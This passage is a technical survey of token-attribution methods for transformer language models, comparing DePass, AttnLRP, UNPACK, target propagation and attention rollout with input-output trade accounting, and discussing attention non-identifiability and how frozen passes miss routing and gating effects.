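Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, apply the approach of DecompX to current language models. Their method has five steps:

1. Give every position a separate vector for each input token. At the start, a token's embedding is in the slot for that token at its own position, and all other slots hold zeros.
2. At each normalisation step, multiply all the vectors at a position by the scale from the original run.
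3. At each attention block, apply the recorded attention weights and the head's matrices to each token's vectors separately, and add the results to that token's slots.
4. At each MLP, divide every neuron's output among the tokens and add each token's share to its slot.
5. At the last position, take the dot product of each token's vector with the output vector of the word to be explained.

The vectors at a position always add up to its actual hidden state, so the final scores add up exactly to the word's logit. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Hong and colleagues report these scores for two possible next words:

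| | Start marker | The | capital | of | France | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DePass, "Paris" | −0.30 | 1.20 | 8.94 | 1.02 | 5.06 | 1.20 |
| DePass, "known" | 0.09 | 1.91 | 6.00 | 1.41 | 1.80 | 1.41 |
| Rollout, either word | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Rollout can't distinguish between the two words because it doesn't use the output. DePass gives "France" a much higher score for "Paris" than for "known", as it should. "Capital" scores even higher than "France" for "Paris", probably because the scores divide up the whole logit, including whatever makes capital cities in general more likely, and not just what favours Paris over Rome.

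Since the vectors are available at every layer, we can also measure how much each token contributes to anything the model computes at intermediate layers. In one text, a feature of Llama 3.1 8B that responds to climate change had an activity of 15.7 at the word "change". DePass assigns 16.5 to "climate", only 0.6 to "change" itself and −1.9 to "In", and the other words account for the rest.

The drawback is the amount of data. A 1,000-token prompt needs 1,000 vectors at each of its 1,000 positions, or about 4 billion numbers per layer in a model whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates.

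Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, avoid this by working from the other end. For any matrix $M$,

$$(Mx) \cdot t = x \cdot (M^{\top} t)$$

so we can either send the token's vector $x$ up through the model and compare it with the target's output vector $t$, or send $t$ down and compare it with $x$. Their method runs the model once and records the activations. Then it sends the target vector down through each MLP and attention block, adding what comes back through the block to what passes through the residual connection. At the bottom, a token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the target vector that has arrived at its position. The same pass also scores every head and neuron, because each one's recorded output can be compared with the target vector at that point.

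In the economists' terms, a backward pass computes one row of the inverse, which covers all the sources of one output. DePass computes the columns, which cover everything each token contributes to. When only one output matters, computing the row is much faster. On Llama 3.1 8B, Jantsch and colleagues measured 5 seconds for their method and 15 for DePass on a set of short factual prompts. On longer reading passages, the times were 129 and 5,452 seconds respectively, with similar peak memory.

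In a fully linear model, the two methods would give identical scores. Their scores differ because each method has its own rules for neurons and attention weights.

### Dividing a neuron's output

Suppose a neuron passes on only positive totals. If it receives 2 from token A and −1 from token B, it outputs 1, and a tracing method needs a rule for how much of that output to attribute to each token.

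One family of answers comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015 that starts with the model's output score and passes it down layer by layer, keeping the total constant. It calls the quantity it passes down relevance. Early versions for transformers skipped the MLPs, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, supply rules for every component. At a function with a single input and a single output, all the relevance passes straight through. At a linear layer, input $i$ receives

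$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

where $w_{ji}x_i$ is what the input supplies to unit $j$, $z_j$ is everything that the unit receives, including its bias, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A therefore gets 2 and B gets −1.

UNPACK, from Chen and colleagues' *Every Component Is a Lookup*, also divides credit in proportion to what each source supplied, but its denominator can't fall below the 0.8 floor described earlier, which comes to 2.4 here. DePass applies a softmax to what the tokens supplied and uses the resulting weights as shares.

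| Rule | Token A | Token B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| UNPACK | 0.83 | −0.42 | 0.42 |
| DePass | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

DePass gives B a small positive share even though B reduced the neuron's activation. A token that supplies nothing also gets a share, because $e^0 = 1$. If A supplies 2 and the other 99 tokens in a prompt supply zero, A gets only about 7% of the neuron's output, and the others share the remaining 93%.

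A related effect appears in Hong and colleagues' examples. In a prompt that begins with "Catalonia", the pieces "Catal" and "onia" score 6.16 and 1.27, a total of 7.43. When DePass treats the word as one unit from the start, it scores 6.38. The scores still add up to the logit, so the missing 1.05 goes to the other words. A proportional rule would give the same total whether we added up the pieces before or after dividing the output.

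Hong and colleagues call the softmax rule a heuristic, but in their tests on factual prompts in Llama 2 7B, it was better than two linear rules at finding tokens whose removal mattered. Removing the top-scoring 10% of tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 81% with the softmax rule, 65% with a rule that subtracts the smallest input before dividing in proportion, and 59% with a rule that divides in direct proportion.

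Many current models use gated neurons, whose output is the product of a gate and a content value, so a method must also choose how to divide the output between the two. Suppose token A sets the gate to 0.5 and token B supplies a content value of 4, so the output is 2. If we freeze the gate, B gets the full 2, and if we freeze the content value, A does. Jantsch and colleagues average the two results, so each token gets 1.

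### Credit for directing attention

A token can also affect the output by changing which tokens a head attends to. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, the second "John" activates heads that detect the repetition. These heads alter the queries of later heads, which then copy "Mary" rather than "John". DePass and Information Flow Routes freeze the attention weights, so they give the second "John" no credit for this effect. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues also miss it.

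Each of the other three methods sends some credit through the attention weights. This is difficult in LRP because a head's output is a product of attention weights and value vectors. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) showed that the usual rule gives the full relevance to each factor, which doubles the total. It corrected this by rescaling the two shares. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations. It treated the attention weights and normalisation scales as constants, which sends all the relevance to the value vectors. A variant called CP-LRP does this for attention.

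Achtibat and colleagues divide the relevance between the two factors and then take the weights' portion back through the softmax. If $x_i$ is the attention score for position $i$, $s_i$ is the resulting weight and $R'_i$ is the relevance that has reached that weight, the score receives

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

A softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the others have none, the scores receive 0.67, −0.24 and 0. These add up to 0.42, and a hidden bias absorbs the other 0.58. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss because a softmax gives equal weights even when every score is zero, so the scores can't account for the whole output.

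The individual values are less stable than the total. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the scores' attributions to 4.02, −2.69 and −0.90. Two models that behave identically could therefore get different attributions.

*Revisiting LRP* criticises all of these rules for ignoring how a transformer encodes position. Because of this omission, the rules fail to keep total relevance constant and lose the relevance that belongs to a token's position in the text.

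Jantsch and colleagues adopt the softmax rule from AttnLRP in a form that is easier to interpret. Along the query and key paths, the credit for attending to position $j$ is the attention weight times

$$(v_j - \bar{v}) \cdot t'$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector at $j$, $\bar{v}$ is the head's average output and $t'$ is the target vector in the head's coordinates. Attending more to a position helps only if its value vector supports the target more than the average does. The method gives half the weight to the value path and a quarter each to the query and key paths.

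UNPACK treats attention heads and MLPs as the same kind of lookup. A head selects among source positions, an MLP selects among neurons, and each outputs a weighted sum of what it selected. The method passes credit down through each component in two stages.

In the first stage, UNPACK divides the component's credit among the source positions or neurons according to how far each one's weighted value vector points in a particular direction. At the top of the model, this is the direction that raises the target word's logit, and further down it is the direction of the component's output.

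The second stage passes each share to the earlier components that produced it. For an MLP, that means whichever components supplied the neuron's input. For a head, the credit splits into three equal branches:

- The key branch goes to the components that wrote to the source position, according to how much each added to the attention score.
- The query branch goes to the components that wrote to the position doing the reading, again according to what each added to the attention score.
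- The value branch goes to the components at the source position, according to how much of the value vector each supplied.

The two stages repeat until all the credit reaches the embeddings. In the "Mary and John" sentence, the query branch allows credit to reach the second "John" through the heads that detect the repetition.

For the first stage, Chen and colleagues also tried dividing credit by attention weight or neuron activity alone. On 50 prompts like the "Mary and John" one, this gave the start marker 29% of the positive credit and ranked it first on 32% of the prompts. Their standard rule gave it 19% and never ranked it first. This is the same effect as in the 0.9 and 0.1 example, but in a real model. The difference was smaller on ordinary text, 9% compared with 6.5%, because ordinary text has more content that shares the credit.

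### What the scores add up to

| | DePass | Layer-wise Target Propagation | Information Flow Routes | AttnLRP | UNPACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Forward | Backward | Backward | Backward | Backward |
| What it freezes | Attention weights, neuron outputs, normalisation scales | Normalisation scales, and one factor of each product at a time | Attention weights, normalisation scales | Nothing outright; it linearises each step around the recorded values | Attention weights, neuron activities, normalisation scales |
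| Nonlinear neurons | Softmax shares | Half through the gate, half through the content | Leaves the MLP whole | Passes relevance straight through, then divides in proportion | Divides in proportion, with a floor |
| Biases | Not in the equations | The softmax's hidden bias absorbs some credit | Not in the equations | Absorb some relevance | Dropped |
| Signs | Positive and negative | Positive and negative | Never negative | Positive and negative | Positive and negative |
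| Total | The logit, exactly | The logit, minus what the softmax absorbs | 1 at each hidden state | The logit, if we count the biases' share | The starting credit, minus what the floor removes |
| Cost | One pass with a vector for every pair of tokens | One forward and one backward pass | One forward pass, then scoring the connections | About one backward pass | One forward pass, then work that grows with the square of the depth |

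UNPACK freezes each attention weight but still assigns credit for it to the components that contributed to the underlying attention score. It does not account for how the weight would change if the score changed.

DePass's token contributions add up exactly to the logit because its shares of each neuron's output always sum to 1. Any other shares that sum to 1 would give the same total, so the exact match is less informative than it sounds. Much of what a neuron writes is learned in training, but DePass credits all of it to the tokens. AttnLRP assigns part of the relevance to biases. For the neuron from the previous section, which receives 2 from A, 0.5 from B and −1 from its bias, AttnLRP assigns 133% of the relevance to A, 33% to B and −67% to the bias.

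Small losses at each layer can also add up. Jantsch and colleagues found that the softmax's hidden bias absorbs about 2.3% per layer on factual prompts, which they describe as a small proportion. At the tokens, the normalised gap between the total credit and the logit was 0.73. The two figures agree if each layer absorbs 2.3% of the original amount, because Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers would then absorb 74%. In that case, the token scores account for only about a quarter of the logit. The simpler method of multiplying each embedding by its gradient left a larger gap of 1.01.

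The number a method starts from also affects the result. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change a model's predictions, but it changes the total that the method has to distribute. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100. When Chen and colleagues started AttnLRP from the raw logit of the predicted word, the total relevance was negative for 99.5% of sentences, and the heatmap was inverted. They fixed this by subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that even a well-chosen logit misses some contributions, because a component can make a word more likely by lowering the logits of competing words.

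### Varying the free choices

Some of these settings, such as UNPACK's floor on small denominators, don't follow from anything in the model. Chen and colleagues tested eight values of this floor on 15 short prompts, checking whether removing high-scoring tokens hurt the prediction more than removing low-scoring ones. With no floor, it did for 53% of prompts, about what chance would give. With every other setting, from 0.2 to 2 times the sum of the absolute values, it did for all 15 prompts.

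So the method needs a floor, but its exact height hardly affects this test. It does affect the size of the scores, which the test doesn't measure because it depends only on the order of the tokens. At a setting of 2, the denominator is always at least twice the sum of the shares' numerators, so at least half the credit disappears at every division.

Chen and colleagues report no such test for the equal weights on the three branches. Jantsch and colleagues varied their weights on factual prompts, shifting weight between the content paths (values, and the content side of gated neurons) and the control paths (queries, keys and gates). Token scores predicted the effects of removal most accurately when the content paths had 50% to 70% of the weight. Scores for heads and neurons were most accurate with about 20% on content and got sharply worse above that.

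They chose 50% as a compromise. If the model itself determined how to divide credit between the information an attention head moves and what directs that movement, the same weights should work for both tokens and components.

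## Do the mixing weights settle how much each token contributed?

Attention rollout and the economists' calculation both derive each source's share from a table of weights. The weights don't determine those shares, because a weight shows how much one position took from another but not which part of the mixture it took. Attention weights have a second problem, because on a long enough text, infinitely many sets of them would give exactly the same output.

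### What goes into a Mexican car

Under the proportionality assumption, everything an industry sells contains the same mix of inputs, whoever buys it. de Gortari (2019), in *Disentangling Global Value Chains*, checked this against Mexican customs records of every import and export shipment in 2014. American inputs made up 74% of the foreign inputs in the vehicles that Mexico sold to the United States, but only 18% in the vehicles it sold to Germany. (These figures assume that each firm uses one mix for all its exports, so they miss any differences within a firm.)

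An input-output table can't show this gap because it records only the Mexican car industry's total purchases and sales. Suppose the industry buys 50 units of American parts and 50 of German parts, and sells half its cars to each country. The table is the same whether every car contains equal amounts of American and German parts or all the American parts go into cars sold to the US.

To find out how much this matters, de Gortari searched for the highest and lowest American shares consistent with a 2014 world table. American value could make up anywhere from 3% to 52% of the $118 billion of finished manufactures that the US imported from Mexico, while the standard calculation gives 18%. The share is highest if Mexico puts as many American inputs as possible into the goods it sells back to the US, and lowest if it uses as few as possible.

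Adding the customs data narrows the range to between 5% and 35%. The range stays wide because customs records leave out purchases within Mexico, so they show how a car's foreign inputs divide among countries but not how much of the car is foreign. The data still rule out the standard estimate of 23% for computers and electronics, where the narrowed range is 5% to 20%. A single figure for all manufactures requires further assumptions about how much Mexican exporters rely on imported inputs and how much value they add. Depending on these assumptions, the estimate is between 25% and 30%, and the paper's headline figure is 30%.

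### How much the chain remembers

The standard calculation is a first-order Markov chain, a random process where each step depends only on the current state. If we trace a dollar backwards from a car buyer to the Mexican car industry, the chance that the next supplier is American is the same wherever the car was going. In de Gortari's version, a second-order chain, that chance also depends on who bought the car. In a third-order chain, it would also depend on what the buyer did with the product, and so on.

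We can't determine from the table which order is right. It covers 44 countries with 56 industries each, or 2,464 producers, which gives about 6 million constraints, one for each pair of seller and buyer. A first-order chain has the same number of input coefficients, and the table fixes all of them. A second-order chain has about 15 billion. The standard model always fits the table perfectly, but this isn't evidence for it, because an enormous number of second-order models do too.

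Merging industries creates the same problem on a smaller scale. In detailed American tables for 2007, computer storage devices account for 14.9% of the value of electronic computers and very little of the value of other electronics. A table that merges these products implies a share of 2.4% for each of them.

### Bounds on rollout

Rollout is also a first-order chain. In the three-token example, position 2 holds 30% token 1 and 70% token 2 after the first layer. The last position then takes 25% of its content from position 2, and rollout assumes that this 25% has the same 30/70 blend. If the last position took only one of the two tokens instead, and everything else stayed the same, the shares would be quite different:

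| What the last position takes from position 2 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average blend (rollout) | 0.285 | 0.355 | 0.36 |
| Only token 1 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Only token 2 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

In the second row, for example, token 1 gets 0.15 through position 1, the whole 0.25 through position 2, and 0.06 through position 3. Token 3 ranks first under rollout, but token 1 or token 2 can rank above it without any change in the attention weights.

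The table holds position 3's own content fixed because most of the 0.6 it keeps comes through the residual connection, which passes everything on. The other 0.1 comes through attention. If that part could also be selective, token 1's share could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.55.

The ambiguity is worse than in trade in one respect. American parts that go into cars for the US can't also go into cars for Germany, so a higher share for one buyer means a lower share for the others. But reading a hidden state doesn't use it up, so every head that reads position 2 could take only the information that came from token 1, whatever the average blend at that position.

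### Heads that read only part of a state

A real attention head can use only part of a hidden state. In BERT-Base, a head's value matrix maps a hidden state of 768 numbers to a value vector of 64, so it discards at least 704 independent directions. Suppose position 2's state is (0.3, 0.7), where the first coordinate comes entirely from token 1 and the second entirely from token 2. A head that reads only the first coordinate gets nothing from token 2 at that position, however large its attention weight there.

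This selectivity can be extreme. *Talking Heads* (2024) examined pairs of heads in which the later one reads what the earlier one wrote. In one example, a head detects repeated words and passes a signal to a later head. In the cases it studied, signals that travelled through value vectors or queries occupied only one or two dimensions of the residual stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) likewise describes each head and MLP neuron as tuned to its own subspaces of the stream.

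Different heads don't always read different things, though. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared the heads in one layer of a model and found only a weak tendency for them to read from distinct subspaces. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* trained transformers on sequences generated by several independent hidden factors. The models stored the factors in separate directions, but some heads still handled several factors at once. So we can't replace rollout's assumption that every head takes the average blend with the opposite assumption that each head takes one token. We have to check what each head reads. (Rollout can't do this even in principle, since it averages the heads in each layer, much as a coarse trade table merges industries.)

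### Different weights, same output

The other problem arises within a single head. Brunner and colleagues proved that if a text is longer than the head dimension (the length of a head's value vectors), the attention weights are generally not identifiable, meaning they can't be determined from the head's output.

Let $n$ be the number of tokens and $d$ the head dimension, which is 64 in BERT-Base. Let row $j$ of a matrix $T$ be the vector that the head would output if it gave position $j$ all its attention. If $A$ holds the attention weights, with one row for each reading position, the head's output is $AT$. The proof has three steps:

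1. $T$ has $n$ rows, but they all come from value vectors with $d$ numbers each, so the rank of $T$ is at most $d$. When $n > d$, there are therefore at least $n - d$ independent vectors $x$ with $xT = 0$. These make up the null space (strictly, the left null space). Adding any of them to a row of $A$ changes the weights but not the output.
2. The new weights must still sum to 1, so the numbers in $x$ must sum to 0. This is one more linear condition, which leaves at least $n - d - 1$ independent directions.
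3. The new weights can't be negative. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every weight has some room to fall, and a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed.

At 128 tokens, each row of weights in a BERT head can change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the output. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, the third step leaves very little room for such changes, because the other weights are already close to zero.

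The smallest example has a head dimension of 1 and three positions, with values of 0, 1 and 2. Weights of (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) give an output of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, as do (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). The middle position's share of the attention ranges from 10% to 90% across these cases, but the head's output is the same, so everything computed from it later in the model is too.

The condition on length is tight, because the weights are normally unique when there are exactly $d + 1$ positions. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) uses this uniqueness to recover the attention weights of a model with one layer and one head. Its algorithm chooses $d + 1$ suitable inputs, observes the outputs and inverts a matrix to solve for the weights.

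Earlier experiments had suggested something similar. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) constructed attention weights that were very different from those of trained models but led to the same predictions, and argued that both sets of weights were equally plausible explanations. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), a reply titled "Attention is not not Explanation" found that the constructed weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. That debate was mostly about recurrent networks with a single attention layer. The theorem applies to any transformer head, and it keeps the head's whole output vector the same, not just the final prediction.

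### Effective attention

To remove the part of the weights that makes no difference, Brunner and colleagues split each row of $A$ into a part in the null space of $T$ and a part perpendicular to it. They call the second part effective attention. In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) describe how to compute it using the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation. The decomposition gives perpendicular directions that span the null space, and subtracting each row's components along these directions leaves the effective attention.

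In the three-position example, all the sets of weights have the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4). The first position gets zero because its value is zero. This looks like the right way to treat an attention sink, and effective attention does roughly the same in BERT. Brunner and colleagues found that using it removed the high average attention to the sentence-separator marker in the middle layers. They also found that effective and ordinary attention were identical for texts under 64 tokens, as the theorem predicts, and became less correlated as texts got longer.

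Sun and Marasović repeated the comparison on five language tasks. On pairs of sentences that might be paraphrases, vertical stripes (many positions attending to the same token) appeared in 47% of ordinary attention maps and 17% of effective ones. Blocks, which show attention within each sentence, rose from 3% to 26%. The separator and punctuation lost most of their weight, but BERT's start marker kept its share. This contradicts Brunner and colleagues' observation, from a single passage, that attention to both the start marker and the separator vanishes. It also conflicts with an earlier result, based on the length of each weighted value vector, that the start marker contributes little.

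I would not put much weight on the exact percentages.

The classifier that sorted the maps was trained on ordinary attention maps, so it may misclassify effective ones. Brunner and colleagues' sample from the same collection of sentence pairs averaged 58 tokens, a length at which the two kinds of attention should be identical, so padding short texts to a fixed length could also account for some of the difference.

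A more basic problem is that effective attention doesn't describe what the head did, because it replaces the weights the head used with different ones. To make the answer unique, it chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares that reproduce the output. The third position supplied 0.6 of the output of 1 with the original weights of (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), but it would have supplied 0.8 with the effective weights.

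A different rule for choosing the weights gives a different answer. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) require the weights to sum to 1 and call the result efficient attention. In the example, this gives each position a weight of one third, including the one whose value is zero. Efficient attention is not always a probability distribution, although they argue that it is. With the same three values, attention weights of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) become (0.758, 0.333, −0.092), and the last of these is negative.

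In the experiments, replacing a model's attention with its efficient version left the predictions unchanged, while replacing one efficient version with another shifted them. This supports the more modest conclusion that the projection isolates the part of the attention pattern that affects the output, even though its entries can't be read as each token's share of the output.

Researchers can also test sinks directly, without a projection. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) set the first token's value vector to zero in heads that gave that token more than 75% of their attention on average, and concluded that the vector carried no useful content there. However, a short value vector isn't always redundant. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that, in models that handle several kinds of media, turning the heads'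 outputs towards the sink's value vector improved performance.

### Could the head have produced the other weights?

The theorem covers any weights that are positive and sum to 1, but a head has to compute its weights from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that this requirement rules out many of the alternative weights. The scores that go into the softmax are dot products of queries and keys, so the rank of the score matrix can't exceed the length of a key vector, usually 64.

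They tested this on film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they used Brunner and colleagues' method to construct 1,000 alternative sets of weights, then calculated the scores needed to produce them. The score matrix always had a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of these alternatives.

This doesn't make the weights unique, and Bhardwaj and colleagues don't claim that it does. Randomly constructed alternatives will almost always have a high rank, but counting degrees of freedom suggests that low-rank alternatives exist too. With $n$ tokens and key and value vectors of length $k$, the attention patterns that queries and keys could produce have $k(2n - k - 1)$ degrees of freedom, while the head's output has only $nk$ numbers. For 128 tokens and vectors of length 64, these are 12,224 and 8,192, so at least 4,032 degrees of freedom should usually be left over.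 That is about half as many as there would be if the patterns didn't have to come from queries and keys.

To avoid the problem, Bhardwaj and colleagues also gave each head value vectors of length 512 and added the heads' outputs together instead of joining them end to end. In a one-layer film-review classifier with keys of length 64, accuracy rose from 80% to 88%, though the new version had more parameters. The weights stayed identifiable up to about 380 tokens rather than the full 512, probably because longer texts contain more words whose vectors are combinations of others.

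### What a transformer lets us observe

A head might have used any of these alternative weights, but on a given run it used one set, computed from its queries and keys, which we can record rather than infer from the output. Position $j$ supplied $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ to position $i$, and this vector is the same even if other weights would have produced the same total. The theorem is a problem for a different claim, that the output would have changed if the head had attended elsewhere. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, concludes that raw attention weights are insufficient evidence for causal claims and that researchers need to intervene on the heads.

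DecompX and DePass also remove the ambiguity about blends by keeping each token's vector separate. They show which part of a mixture a head took, so they don't need the proportionality assumption when information moves through attention. To do the same for trade, economists would need a record of every sale between firms, including what each purchase went into, but no such record exists for the world economy.

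## Which parts of a transformer break the linear accounting?

Methods that keep each token's vector separate show exactly what every head takes from every position, but only in a frozen pass, which treats the attention weights, MLP gates and normalisation scales as constants. These values also depend on the tokens, so a token's contribution leaves out any effect the token has on the output by changing them.

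A frozen pass gives the same output as the real one by construction, so the match does not reveal that anything is missing and is no evidence that the contributions are right. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computed the frozen pass of several Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models as explicit matrices, one for each prompt token. Multiplying each embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about one millionth. *DifFRACT* (2026) freezes the same kinds of components in image generators, again without changing the output on the original input.

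Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by itself, so an input of 3 gives 9. If we freeze one factor at 3, the neuron becomes $3x$, which also gives 9. For an input of 3.1, the true output is 9.61, but the frozen version gives 9.3. Extrapolating from 3 using the gradient there, which is 6, gives 9.6, which is much closer. For an input of 0, the frozen version correctly gives 0, while the gradient extrapolation gives −9.

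Here, a frozen pass correctly predicts the effect of removing the input but not the effect of small changes to it, so it is not a tangent to the real model. With several inputs, it can also mispredict the effect of removal.

### Routing

Suppose a head reads from two sources, A with a value of +1 and B with a value of −1. A third token, the selector, supplies the query from the reading position. Its own value vector is zero, and it receives almost no attention weight. With this query, A scores 3.9 and B scores 0, so their attention weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, and the output is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96.

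The frozen pass assigns contributions of 0.98 to A, −0.02 to B and 0 to the selector. But replacing the selector with a word that favours B equally strongly changes the output from 0.96 to −0.96.

The gradient isn't much help either, because the softmax is nearly saturated. At the current scores, the output changes by only 0.04 for each point of difference between them. Reversing the scores changes the difference by 7.8 points, so the gradient predicts a change of 0.31, but the actual change is 1.92.

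Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which their attribution graphs were "essentially useless" for this reason. One prompt mentions Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", after which Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention scores. A score is a product of two hidden states, one at the reading position and one at the source. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a small number of features, and multiply out the two sums:

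$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_a \sum_b f_a\, g_b\, \big(u_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_b\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

$W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices, $f_a$ and $g_b$ are the activities of features at the two positions, and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the features' directions. Each term belongs to a pair of features, and these terms plus the bias and error terms add up exactly to the score. With 100 active features at each position, a single score involves 10,000 pairs.

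Kamath and colleagues also measure how much each head contributed to each link in the graph, so they know which heads' scores to explain. Distant layers are connected by too many chains of heads to measure this, so they put features at every layer and each link crosses only one layer. As a result, links through the MLPs are no longer linear.

For "Aunt Sally", the important heads attended to any name and, separately, to the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the attention scores of 3% to 10% of the heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts instead, even though the information available for copying was unchanged. A frozen pass can't represent this kind of effect.

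The method also revealed unexpected mechanisms. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, information from "banana" feeds the answer, but "yellow" makes one group of heads attend to "banana" and "red" makes another group do so. Kamath and colleagues had guessed that the model works out the banana's colour and compares it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. When they suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side, the answer flipped to "No". The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

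The colour word therefore acts much like the selector, although it can also contribute its own content. Crediting "banana" for the information that moved would leave out the colour word, which determined the answer.

Explaining one score doesn't fully explain an attention weight, because the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at all positions. For example, if a pair of features adds 3 to the score of every source, it could be the top pair at each position but have no effect on the weights. Kamath and colleagues list the scores at all positions, including negative terms, but people still have to compare them by hand to find the differences that matter.

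Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, analyze the attention weight itself. Their method, ACC++, splits the output of each earlier component into signals, one for each direction that the head's query-key matrix distinguishes. It then uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal raised the weight on the chosen source relative to competing sources. Integrated gradients average the gradient over many steps between a baseline and the actual input, so they can pick up changes that a single gradient at a saturated point would miss. Finally, ACC++ removes the highest-scoring signals one by one, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

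On sentences like the "Mary and John" one, the resulting graphs for GPT-2 Small had 154 links on average, compared with 639 for an earlier version that used a linear substitute for the softmax. In Gemma-2 2B, the number fell from 7,086 to 215. The new version also defines signals more narrowly, so the reduction can't be attributed entirely to the softmax calculation. A smaller graph isn't necessarily easy to read. By Franco and colleagues' statistical test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small had a meaningful short description, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B did.

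Another option is to change the model so there is less routing to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further to attend to fewer positions. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of the attribution in a graph. The resulting graphs are more manageable, but they describe the retrained model rather than the original.

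### From pairs to tokens

Suppose a query feature with an activity of 2 and a key feature with an activity of 3 are multiplied, adding 6 to an attention score. Removing either feature removes the whole 6, so crediting each with its removal effect would assign 12 in total. The product doesn't determine how to divide the 6 between them. We could split it equally or give it all to either feature.

After this choice, two steps remain before we have a score for each token. Each feature may depend on several tokens, so we have to divide its credit again. We also have to convert a change in the attention score into a change in the output, which depends on the softmax and on the value vectors at all the competing positions. In the selector example, the product of the selector's query and A's key contributes 3.9 to an attention score. We can't add that number to A's contribution of 0.98, because the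 two measure different things.

The results of equal splitting depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the model multiplies 2 and 3 first, the last step gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the product of the other two, which then get 6 each. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The output is the same in both cases, and setting any one factor to zero lowers it by 24.

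You et al. tested whether this matters in practice on two small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied queries, keys and values in different orders. AttnLRP, which splits products equally, gave the two networks scores with a correlation of only 0.79. Neither network had a softmax, which prevents this exact reordering in a standard transformer. The example still shows that the function a network computes doesn't determine the split.

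Sending credit through the attention weights can make a method worse at predicting what happens when tokens are removed. You et al. compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which treats the weights as constants, on BERT classifiers. On short film reviews, CP-LRP had a correlation of 0.52 with the effects of masking single tokens, and AttnLRP had 0.22. On longer reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Holding the weights constant helped most in the middle and later layers.

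Routing may still be important. AttnLRP's softmax rule uses the gradient at the current scores, which can be tiny even when a token has a large effect, as in the selector example. A poor estimate of the credit for routing may be worse than none, at least for sentiment classification, where the content of a few words often decides the answer.

### Gates

A neuron that computes $\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$ outputs 0.5 when both inputs are 1. In the frozen pass, the gate is fully open, so each input contributes 1 and the bias contributes −1.5, which correctly add up to 0.5. But removing either input lowers the real output by only 0.5, because it can't go below zero. The frozen pass predicts a drop of 1, to −0.5, which this neuron can never output.

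A closed gate causes the opposite problem. If $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = -1$, the total is −0.5, the neuron outputs zero, and the frozen pass gives both inputs zero contribution. But removing $x_2$ would turn the neuron on, with an output of 0.5. Ameisen and colleagues found a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress features that make the model decline to answer. Their graphs normally include only active features, so a feature that matters because it was suppressed doesn't appear.

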